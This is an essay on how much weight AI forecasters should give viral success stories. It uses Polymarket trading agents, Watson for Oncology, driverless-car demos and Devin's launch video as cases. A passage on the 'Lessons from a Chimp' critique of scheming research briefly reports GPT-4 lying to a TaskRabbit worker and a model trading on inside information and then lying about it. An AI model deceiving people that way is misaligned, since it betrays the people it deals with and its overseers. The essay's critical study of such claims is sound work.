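# How much weight viral AI success stories should carry in forecasts

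## What a success story can tell a forecaster

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do, how reliably they will do it, and how much they will change work and the economy. Some of their evidence comes from systematic sources such as benchmarks, surveys and company accounts, and some comes from success stories, which are publicised accounts of one case in which an AI system did something impressive or profitable. People share these stories because they are impressive, so the cases that reach a forecaster are not a fair sample of all attempts. Statisticians call this selection, meaning any process that makes some outcomes more likely than others to reach an audience. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted or succeeded. To correct for it, a forecaster needs the denominator, which is the total number of attempts, including failed and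 unreported ones, but nobody knows that number for most viral AI stories.

In March 2026 a user of the social network X reported making $43,800 overnight with an AI agent (a language model that takes actions on a computer by itself). The user had set up the agent with a tool called OpenClaw to trade on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if a given event happens. According to NDTV's *X User Says AI Alert Helped Him*, the agent followed foreign news sources, including Japanese government feeds and European Parliament livestreams, and looked for markets whose prices had not caught up while American traders slept. At 3:47 one morning it sent the user a request to put $12,000 into six markets that would resolve within 90 minutes. The user typed "yes" and went back to sleep. Some readers took the post as a sign of where trading was going, while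 others called it a scam and pointed out that screenshots prove little.

The numbers in the post are at least consistent with one another. The user reported buying at between 15 and 31 cents and collecting between 95 cents and a dollar. At those prices, $12,000 would bring a profit of between $25,000 and $68,000, and $43,800 falls inside that range. A forecaster can check little else, and still has to decide whether and how to change their view of AI agents.

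### Ceiling, typical success rate and diffusion

What a success story can tell a forecaster depends on whether the forecaster wants to estimate the ceiling, the typical success rate or diffusion. The ceiling is the best result a system can reach with favourable conditions, help and repeated tries. In the Polymarket story, the question about the ceiling is whether any agent, with the right news feeds and a competent owner, can find mispriced contracts and profit from them. The typical success rate is the share of ordinary attempts at a kind of task that succeed, such as the share of people who point an agent at Polymarket and end up ahead. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use, measured by users, output or money, and the technology's economic effect depends on it.

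One person's gain can be very different from the total gain across everyone, and trading is a good example. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that Polymarket's users trade with one another, not against the platform. One trader's gain is therefore broadly another's loss. A strategy that relies on prices being slow to adjust should also stop being profitable once enough agents use it. Even if the story is true and thousands of people copy it, most of the result would be money moving from some traders to others.

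Better evidence on the typical success rate comes from the same weeks. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, from 12 January to 9 March 2026, with no human overriding individual trades. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their stake. On Polymarket, where the same models also traded real money from 9 February, five lost between 0.09% and 2.68% and the sixth placed no trades. The models had a standard prompt, web search and a place to keep notes, so this is weak evidence about how well an AI could do at best. A purpose-built agent with its own news feeds might well do better, and so might the stronger models released since. The study is decent evidence about what usually happened when someone let a capable model trade on these markets that winter.

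One of the six, a test version of xAI's Grok, was up 15.5% on 6 February. A screenshot posted that evening would have been genuine, but by 9 March the account was down 20.0%.

Other trading contests look similar. In Alpha Arena, a cryptocurrency contest in late 2025, four of the six models finished with less than the $10,000 they started with, and ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a six-week Hong Kong trial of live trading in which one model gained nearly 10% and another lost 15.1%. An account of only the winner of either contest would be accurate but would mislead readers about how the models did overall.

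The gap is even wider among people who invested in crypto platforms supposedly run by AI agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that 575,246 wallets, 62.2% of the total, had lost money, while the top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains. The largest single profit, which could easily become a success story, was $158.2 million.

Forecasters disagree about how much attention AI's peak and average performance each deserve. *AI's Reliability Gap* criticises most analysts for caring more about the peak than the average. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

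### Likelihood ratios and filtered evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how far evidence should move a belief. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. Heads is twice as probable under the first hypothesis, so each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Each new head multiplies the odds by that ratio, so even odds become 2 to 1 after one head (a probability of 67%) and 8 to 1 after three heads in a row (89%). Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however striking it is.

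Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, asked in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) what a listener should make of true statements from a speaker who chooses which truths to mention. LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In the version of Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences, a speaker flips a coin ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky concluded that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose what to report.

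The same report of three heads can imply very different probabilities of a heads bias, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker settled on those three flips before tossing the coin, the heads count in full and the probability is 89%. If the speaker names every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 16 to 1 against a heads bias and the probability is about 6%. If the speaker always picks three heads at random whenever at least three turn up, the probability is 59%, because at least three heads turn up 99.7% of the time with the heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with the tails-biased coin, a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1.

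A viral success story is usually like a report from someone who went looking for a coin that landed heads, so a forecaster needs a rough model of the search.

### One success among N attempts

Suppose people make N attempts at something, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest. All of them fail with probability (1 - p)^N. So at least one succeeds with probability

S = 1 - (1 - p)^N

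A forecaster might compare two hypotheses about an agent's typical success rate: 20%, which would make it fairly useful, and 2%, which would make it a curiosity. If the forecaster picks one attempt at random before anyone knows the result, and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the useful agent. If the forecaster learns only that at least one of 20 people who each tried once succeeded, the probability of that is 98.8% under the first hypothesis and 33.2% under the second, so the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. With 1,000 people, at least one success is practically certain under either hypothesis, so learning of one provides practically no evidence for either.

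| Attempts behind the story (N) | S if p = 20% | S if p = 2% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 9.6% | 7 to 1 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 33.2% | 3 to 1 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86.7% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 1 to 1 |

As a rule of thumb, a lone success no longer helps distinguish the two rates once the number of attempts is well past one divided by the lower rate, or 50 here. This is because the forecaster hears only that at least one attempt succeeded. A report that 200 of the 1,000 had succeeded would settle the matter in favour of 20%. The model also treats all attempts as alike, which they are not. If the person who succeeded was unusually skilled or had unusually good data, the story is an even poorer guide to what an ordinary user should expect.

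N might be large for the Polymarket story. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* uses a dataset of 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets up to 29 March 2026, though one person may hold several wallets. The user's profit implies an average purchase price of roughly 21 cents. If those prices were fair and the six outcomes were independent, the chance of winning all six bets was about one in 10,000. But if every wallet had placed one such set of six bets, a couple of hundred would have won them all by luck, so the long odds alone don't establish skill. Nobody knows how many wallets placed similar bets, or how many of those had an AI agent behind them, so N remains unknown.

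*Whether Is Not When* (2026) gives direct evidence on luck and skill in this market, though it does not separate AI agents from human traders. It examined 13,241 accounts that had repeatedly bet on the date by which something would happen. Of these, 7.8% had a profit from timing that was statistically significant at the 5% level, which about 5% would reach by chance. An estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had true skill. So at least half of the accounts with an impressive record probably owed it to luck, and a single screenshot cannot show which traders are skilled. Some traders do have skill, though, since 22.5% of the accounts that stood out in the earlier half of the data also stood out in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

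### Stories with no success behind them

So far the model has assumed that the success happened. Some stories are false, and many more are embellished. Two further numbers cover this. Let t be the chance that a real success gets publicised, and f the chance that an equivalent story circulates without one. Then

P(story) = S × t + (1 - S) × f

For the question of the ceiling, the two hypotheses are that the feat is possible and that it is impossible. If it is impossible, S is zero and the probability of hearing the story is f. If it is possible and many people are trying, S is close to 1 and the probability is close to t. The likelihood ratio is therefore about t/f, which is 3 to 1 when t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. A forecaster who gave the feat a 50% chance of being possible should move to 75%, and one who gave it 10% should move to 25%. These are meaningful updates, but much smaller than the ones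 most people feel like making when they see the video.

False stories weaken inferences about the typical success rate even more. With the same t and f, the likelihood ratio favoring a 20% success rate over a 2% rate drops from 3 to about 1.8 if there were 20 attempts. If there was only one attempt, it drops from 10 to about 1.3, because even an agent with a 20% success rate fails four times in five, and each failure can still produce a false story. Whatever the number of attempts, the ratio never gets much above 2.

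The value f = 0.3 is only an illustration, but there is good reason to think f is not small for stories about easy money on Polymarket. *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Long, Ostroff and colleagues (2026), reviewed 1,105 promotional videos by ten creators whom the company's marketing contractor had singled out for reposting. In 778 of the videos, the creator appeared to place a bet, but all of these bets were fake and made on near-perfect copies of the site. In 118 videos, creators celebrated wins totaling almost $900,000 on bets that would have lost more than $166,000 if they had been real. Polymarket replied that it was committed to accurate and fair markets and would audit its promotional content. The videos showed people betting, not AI agents, and a sample of ten paid creators can't tell us how often strangers on X invent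 stories. But the videos do show that someone had the money and the motive to fabricate this kind of story in bulk.

The campaign's contractor also paid large numbers of people to repost clips, expecting that one would eventually take off, though most went almost unseen. With enough reposts, even a weak story is nearly certain to reach somebody's feed. One video had 151 views after about a month and a half, and then a clip from it passed 2 million views on YouTube, according to Tech Brew's *Polymarket’s $1.9 million fiction*.

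Some viral stories of AI agents acting on their own came from Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, where agents seemed to found religions and debate their own consciousness. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six of these viral phenomena back to the accounts that started them. Four showed signs of human involvement, such as irregular posting times or a steep decline after the platform restarted; one resulted from the platform's design, and one gave mixed signals. Posting times are indirect evidence and cannot prove that a person wrote any particular post. Still, a forecaster who treated those posts as evidence of spontaneous machine behaviour would have done badly.

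Both t and f vary widely with the type of story. A trader who has found a real gap in the market has a reason to keep quiet, because publicity would close the gap. That lowers t towards f, and the ratio towards 1. Other successes are very hard to fake, such as a computer-checked mathematical proof, which anyone can run through the checker again. If f is 0.01 and t is 0.9, the ratio is 90 to 1, and one story is nearly enough to settle whether the thing can happen.

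### Two attitudes to anecdotes

People who think about AI disagree about how much weight to give viral success stories, and both sides have a good case. One side holds that anecdotes mislead and that forecasters should mostly ignore them. Companies display their best results, journalists compete for attention, and users share what astonishes them, while failures are repetitive and dull. The public therefore judges each generation of models by its best visible output. The models do improve, but at every stage people mistake a rare performance for a dependable one, an error that can be called the 99th percentile illusion. The error distorts forecasts about jobs or autonomous agents, because replacing workers takes a system that performs reliably in varied conditions without much help.

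Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the most detailed version of this case in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They criticize research on whether AI models "scheme" (covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend) by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Such moments persuaded many researchers that apes could talk. The researchers wrote down the most impressive feats and did not ask how often they would occur by chance. An animal that signs all day for years will eventually produce an apt pair of signs.

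The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, recorded and counted every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange. In the model's terms, Terrace supplied the denominator and found that f was high.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in writing about AI. In one much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. Retellings usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues advise anyone who presents a striking example to also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

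A single success can show what is possible, which is often what a forecaster most needs to know. Summerfield and colleagues criticise an experiment in which a model traded on inside information and then lied about it, but the paper reporting it presented this single example as "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. *Hurtling through 2026*, which scored predictions made for the year, counted one as decisively achieved because several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical AI system's score on olympiad problems did not affect that judgement. Some researchers now deliberately gather this kind of evidence through open-world evaluations, which are documented tests on one or a few long, real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends them as a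 complement to benchmarks.

Summerfield and colleagues answer the existence-proof argument with an example from tennis. A player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only repeated calls can show which. This seems right about tendencies, which research on scheming tries to measure. It has less force against a question about the ceiling, where one well-documented success provides most of the evidence and the remaining doubt is about f. They also concede that the ape comparison fails in one respect. Chimpanzees were not getting better every few months, and AI models are, so even a carefully measured frequency from last year may be a poor guide to this year.

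Yudkowsky warned against using selection as an excuse to throw out any evidence one dislikes. A true statement from a biased speaker is still evidence. In a comment under the essay, he added that each point a clever advocate lists in favour of a claim should raise the listener's confidence, because a false claim would tend to run out of points sooner. Confidence should drop when the advocate stops, because no more points are coming. The same reasoning applies to viral stories. If agents that earn money overnight on Polymarket were common, one would expect other users to post similar accounts, with trading records that strangers could check. If months go by and only the original screenshot exists, the lack of further accounts is evidence against such agents being common.

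## IBM Watson and driverless cars

In February 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on national television. About a year later Google published a video in which Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, sat behind the wheel of a car that drove him to a Taco Bell. Both demonstrations were real, and they encouraged confident predictions that computers would soon advise doctors on cancer and that cars would soon drive themselves. IBM sold its Watson Health products in 2022. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week.

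The outcomes of the IBM Watson and driverless car stories are known, so a forecaster can check how well the evidence available at the time predicted them. Most of the AI success stories of 2026 can't be checked this way yet.

### Watson and cancer

Watson finished its Jeopardy! match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. For each clue it searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored them, and buzzed in if its confidence in the best one was high enough. This suited the show, where a clue has one accepted answer that someone has usually written down. Cancer doctors often have several defensible treatments to choose from, and the result of their choice may take years to appear. The win was therefore strong evidence of how well Watson could do at trivia, but weak evidence of how it would perform in medicine.

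Hospitals and journalists were enthusiastic anyway. Science-Based Medicine, a site that scrutinises medical claims, recalled headlines such as "The future of health care could be elementary with Watson." The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center began working with IBM in 2012, according to Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) explains that the two planned a tool to analyse the medical records of leukemia and lung cancer patients, so that doctors could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials.

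MD Anderson, a leading cancer hospital, shelved the tool in late 2016 after four years of work. The project had cost more than $62.1 million, according to a University of Texas audit that became public in January 2017 and was reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The auditors found that the center had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). Because they were reviewing procurement, their report is poor evidence on whether the software worked. University officials told Xconomy that they were looking for partners for similar work and had not excluded IBM.

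Watson for Oncology was a separate product, which IBM developed with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and began selling in 2014. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation of it, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. According to the version carried by the public broadcaster KQED, STAT found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted the system and that it was still struggling to learn about different forms of cancer. Doctors outside the United States complained that its advice was biased towards American patients and methods.

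STAT's second investigation, in July 2018, used IBM's own slides. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented them in June and July 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. The slides reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" while IBM was promoting the product to hospitals around the world, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* reports that the slides attributed the errors to Watson's training, in which engineers and doctors had used a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones and relied on the preferences of a few specialists.

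IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients had come to harm. IBM also said that 230 hospitals used the product, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). That is several times the number STAT had counted less than a year earlier. The product may have spread quickly in between, or IBM may have defined use more loosely than STAT did.

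### Why agreement with doctors did not show a benefit

Researchers, many of them at Asian hospitals, tested Watson for Oncology by measuring how often it agreed with doctors. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the charts of patients whom a team of specialists at one Korean hospital had seen between November 2016 and April 2017. Watson sorted each patient's treatment options into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the researchers compared these with the team's choices.

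*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies of this kind, with 2,463 patients. It counted agreement when the team's choice fell into either of Watson's top two categories. This standard is generous because a tool that lists most sensible treatments as worth considering will agree with almost any competent doctor.

Watson's agreement with doctors was often high but varied a good deal. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that Watson agreed with doctors in India in 93% of breast cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. It also includes a Thai study of 590 cases, in which agreement on past patients was 81% overall, ranging from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. For new patients with rectal cancer, agreement was only 76%. At a Shanghai hospital, agreement was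 91% over 250 colorectal cases and 72% for stage II rectal cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*.

None of these numbers is evidence that Watson helped anyone. Watson could improve a patient's treatment only when it disagreed with the doctor, was right, and the doctor followed its advice. With a 93% agreement rate, that could have happened in at most 7% of cases, and the rate doesn't measure who was right in those. In one Chinese study, the main reason for disagreement was that patients could not afford the recommended treatment, which isn't a medical error by the doctor or Watson.

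An agreement rate of 80% or 90% is about as probable if Watson adds nothing as if it improves care, because well-trained doctors and a system trained by such doctors will usually pick the same standard treatments. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. A very low agreement rate would have been evidence against Watson, but a high one was only weak evidence that it improved care.

Better study designs were available. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of similar tools, includes a breast cancer study that compared decisions made with and without a program called OncoDoc2. The agreement rate was 72.9% without the program and 93.4% with it. This comparison measures the program's effect on decisions, but not on survival.

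Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied the prognosis of gastric cancer patients in China, but used past records. Doctors may depart from standard advice because a patient is frail or poor, and those patients would probably do worse whatever Watson suggested. Only a trial that assigned patients or doctors to Watson at random could have separated the effect of Watson's advice from the effects of frailty and poverty.

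IBM and its customers did not wait for proof that Watson was safe and effective. In 2017, Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, argued that sellers should have to provide such proof before doctors use a system like Watson on patients. Her comment is quoted on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's page *IBM pitched Watson as a revolution in cancer care. It's nowhere close*. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm.

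### The Google and Tesla videos

Google filmed Mahan's drive on a route it had carefully programmed, and described the drive as a technical experiment. In late 2015, Mahan rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) calls this the world's first truly self-driving ride on public roads.

By then people in the industry were giving dates. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in a 2015 talk that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in ride-hailing fleets in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. BloombergNEF reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised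 an autonomous trip from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. All four forecasts missed their dates. They came from people with a company to promote, and forecasters should have discounted them for that reason alone.

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving on streets and a highway, then parking. In a caption, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Musk tweeted that the car drove itself with "no human input at all".

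In a July 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the team had made the video. According to *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, the team had mapped the route in 3D in advance. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy testified that the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", and that the video did not show what customers could buy. By his account, the video showed the most the system might achieve, but neither Musk nor the caption told viewers so.

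The testimony took more than six years to become public. But a forecaster could have learned much of what mattered within about four months, because California made companies testing self-driving cars report how often a human had to take over. Tesla reported 182 takeovers in 550 miles for 2016, or about one every three miles. It drove 96% of those miles over three rainy days in October, mainly to film advertising, according to an article carried by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

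These figures allow a rough estimate of how many attempts a flawless drive would take. Suppose the route was ten miles long and takeovers came at random at the reported rate. About 4% of runs, or one in 27, would then need no takeover. The 550 miles would cover 55 runs, so Tesla could have expected about two without a takeover. The true route length and number of attempts were probably different, and a crew that practises one route gets better at it. Even so, a car that needed help every few minutes could easily have produced a single flawless drive.

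### California's disengagement reports

California called these takeovers disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to record each time the self-driving mode was switched off because the technology had failed or because safe driving required it. The first reports covered 2014 and 2015. Google reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, and Tesla reported none, according to another article on Consumer Watchdog's site.

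*The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Harris's article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, examines the 2,578 disengagements that nine companies reported for 2016. Waymo reported 124 in 635,868 miles, cutting its rate from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles in a year. Bosch reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had more than 500 per thousand miles when it began testing in June 2015 and fewer than 3 by September 2016.

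The reports had serious flaws, which Harris described at the time. Companies counted differently. Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, but the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. Some companies tested on easy roads and others on hard ones, and some tested mostly outside California. Tesla reported zero for 2015, either because it had not tested on the state's public roads or because its cars had driven perfectly. Companies also had a reason to prefer low numbers.

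California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since dropped the requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, for rules completed in 2026, says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably and make a test driver take over. The DMV's judgement seems right for comparing companies' safety, but a forecaster in early 2017 only needed to know roughly how far each company was from removing the driver. The difference between one takeover every three miles and one every 5,000 helps to answer that, even if the counting rules account for much of it.

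The most useful number in the reports, which got less attention, was Waymo's calculation of how many disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had done nothing. There were nine in 2016, compared with 13 in the previous report, or one about every 71,000 miles instead of one every 33,000. A typical American motorist, driving 13,500 miles a year, would take about five years to cover 71,000 miles, and few motorists hit something that often. So Waymo's cars were not yet ready to go without a driver, but they were close.

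The collision figure had improved about twofold, while the headline disengagement rate had improved fourfold. A forecaster who extended the fourfold trend would have expected about 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles in 2017. The actual figure was about 0.18, hardly better than the year before.

### From one ride to half a million a week

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In 2026 it passed 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as two years earlier, according to the technology industry group NetChoice.

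Waymo also publishes the best evidence on how well the cars drive. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It reports about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

Companies must report very minor crashes involving automated cars to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported. It also weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. However, Waymo chose the method and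 has an interest in the result.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published an independent check. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, they found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard than human drivers did. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

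Results varied by city. The police-reportable crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Freeways are a weak point for Waymo. The company stopped driving on them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and returned in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In November, three cars entered another construction closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and one appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. A driver's video of that attempt spread widely on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo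 on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called the cars' driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides in all five operating areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

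The ban does not contradict the crash data, since Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and the data cover only surface streets in five metropolitan areas. A rare kind of mistake that could kill several road workers at once would also take a long time to show up in the data. In its 2017 article, Waymo listed construction zones among the complex tasks it had taught its cars to handle. The cars could handle them then in the sense that they sometimes or usually did, but nine years later they still did not do so reliably enough on freeways to satisfy the regulator.

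### What a forecaster could have known

| Years after the demonstration | Watson (*Jeopardy!* win, 2011) | Driverless cars (Google's video, 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | IBM starts selling Watson for Oncology | First ride on public roads with nobody to take over |
| 6 | STAT counts a few dozen hospitals | No driverless service open to the public |
| 7 to 8 | IBM counts 230 hospitals | Waymo opens its service in Phoenix |
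| 11 | IBM sells the business | 10,000 rides a week |
| 14 | | More than 500,000 rides a week |

For the first seven years, Watson looked like the more successful technology. It had paying customers on several continents, while Google was still using test drivers and repeatedly missing its target dates. Tesla's video took even longer to lead to measured use. In January 2023 Tesla still said its features "do not make the vehicle autonomous", and when it opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car.

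Sales were a poor guide because the two products left the risk of error with different people. A mistake in either could kill someone, but a doctor using Watson still made the decision and would catch most bad advice. IBM could therefore sell Watson before it worked well, and a hospital could buy it without relying on it. A driverless taxi has no driver to catch its mistakes, so Waymo had to be confident in the cars before opening the service. The number of rides is therefore evidence that the cars work.

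The harm an error can do also explains much of the lag. In the mid-2010s, about 1.1 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have had to drive about 270 million miles without a death. At the pace of Waymo's 2016 testing in California, that would have taken more than 400 years. Companies can start a service on weaker evidence, and Waymo did, but this calculation was good reason in 2016 to doubt that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021. Waymo reached 271.3 million driverless miles only in June 2026.

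The two cases differed most in what people measured. A driving mistake usually shows within seconds, so engineers can count mistakes per mile and watch the rate fall. Waymo also learned from its cars' mistakes by simulating hundreds or sometimes thousands of variations on a single disengagement. The quality of a cancer recommendation may not show for years, and the studies of Watson measured its agreement with doctors, which could not have revealed whether it improved patients' health. A forecaster in 2016 could not have known that Watson would fail, but could have noticed that nobody was collecting the evidence needed to show that it worked.

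The driverless car demonstration was also closer to the promised use than Watson's was. Mahan's car did the job people wanted, but on a prepared route. Watson won a quiz, and the claim that it would be good at oncology was an extrapolation to a task with different data and no answer key.

California required driverless car companies to report their failures publicly every year, though the reports were flawed. Watson's failures were private. IBM documented its unsafe recommendations in internal slides, which stayed private until someone gave them to STAT, and the MD Anderson audit came from accountants checking contracts. Every medical tool has some failures, so a forecaster who found none published for a product sold in several countries should have taken this as a sign that no one was reporting them.

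These signs are easy to overrate because they are easier to pick out now that the outcomes are known. Cruise had them too. It reported its disengagements, and its rate fell more than a hundredfold in little over a year. But in October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis.

An analysis by the California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and describes Waymo as the only one with a permit to deploy. Waymo is one success from a large group. Public failure counts were a reason to expect that some company would make driverless cars work, but a much weaker reason to bet on any particular one.

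They were a still weaker guide to dates. Even in 2025, when Waymo had five years of public service and a clean series of ride counts, eWeek extended the recent growth rate and concluded that Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026. Waymo reached about half that number.

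## The Devin video and the market for freelance work

In March 2024, seven years after Tesla's video, a start-up called Cognition made a similar claim about software work when it introduced Devin, an AI agent it called a software engineer. Devin worked on its own computer with a web browser, a code editor and a command line. One launch video showed it taking a job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and installing and running a machine-learning project with no human help. Cognition told viewers they could watch Devin earn money for the work.

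Cognition had good credentials when it released the video. It had raised $21 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and its team included gold medallists from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Only a select group could use Devin at first, so most people who shared the video could not test it. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) recall "breathless tweets" about a revolution in software development, but they found few detailed accounts by people who had used the product.

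### What the client had asked for

In April 2024 a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, and who uses AI coding tools himself, published a rebuttal that went through the video almost frame by frame. He began with the job posting, in which the client asked for instructions for running the project on EC2, Amazon's rented servers. Devin wrote code, which the client had not requested.

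The project's README file already contained the instructions the client needed. Although the project was old, they still worked after a one-line change. Devin only had to run a couple of scripts included in the project. The developer did the job in about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's chat window showed Devin working for many hours and into the next day.

The video also showed Devin finding and fixing errors in files that did not exist in the client's project. Some of the errors were of a kind that human programmers don't make. The developer inferred that Devin had written the files itself and was correcting its own mistakes, but a viewer could not easily have told this from repairs to the client's code. Devin had also written its own low-level loop to read a file, though the standard library already does this, and had run a command that picked out the first five lines of a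 file and then the last five of those five. A long plan with ticked boxes made all this look like progress on a difficult job.

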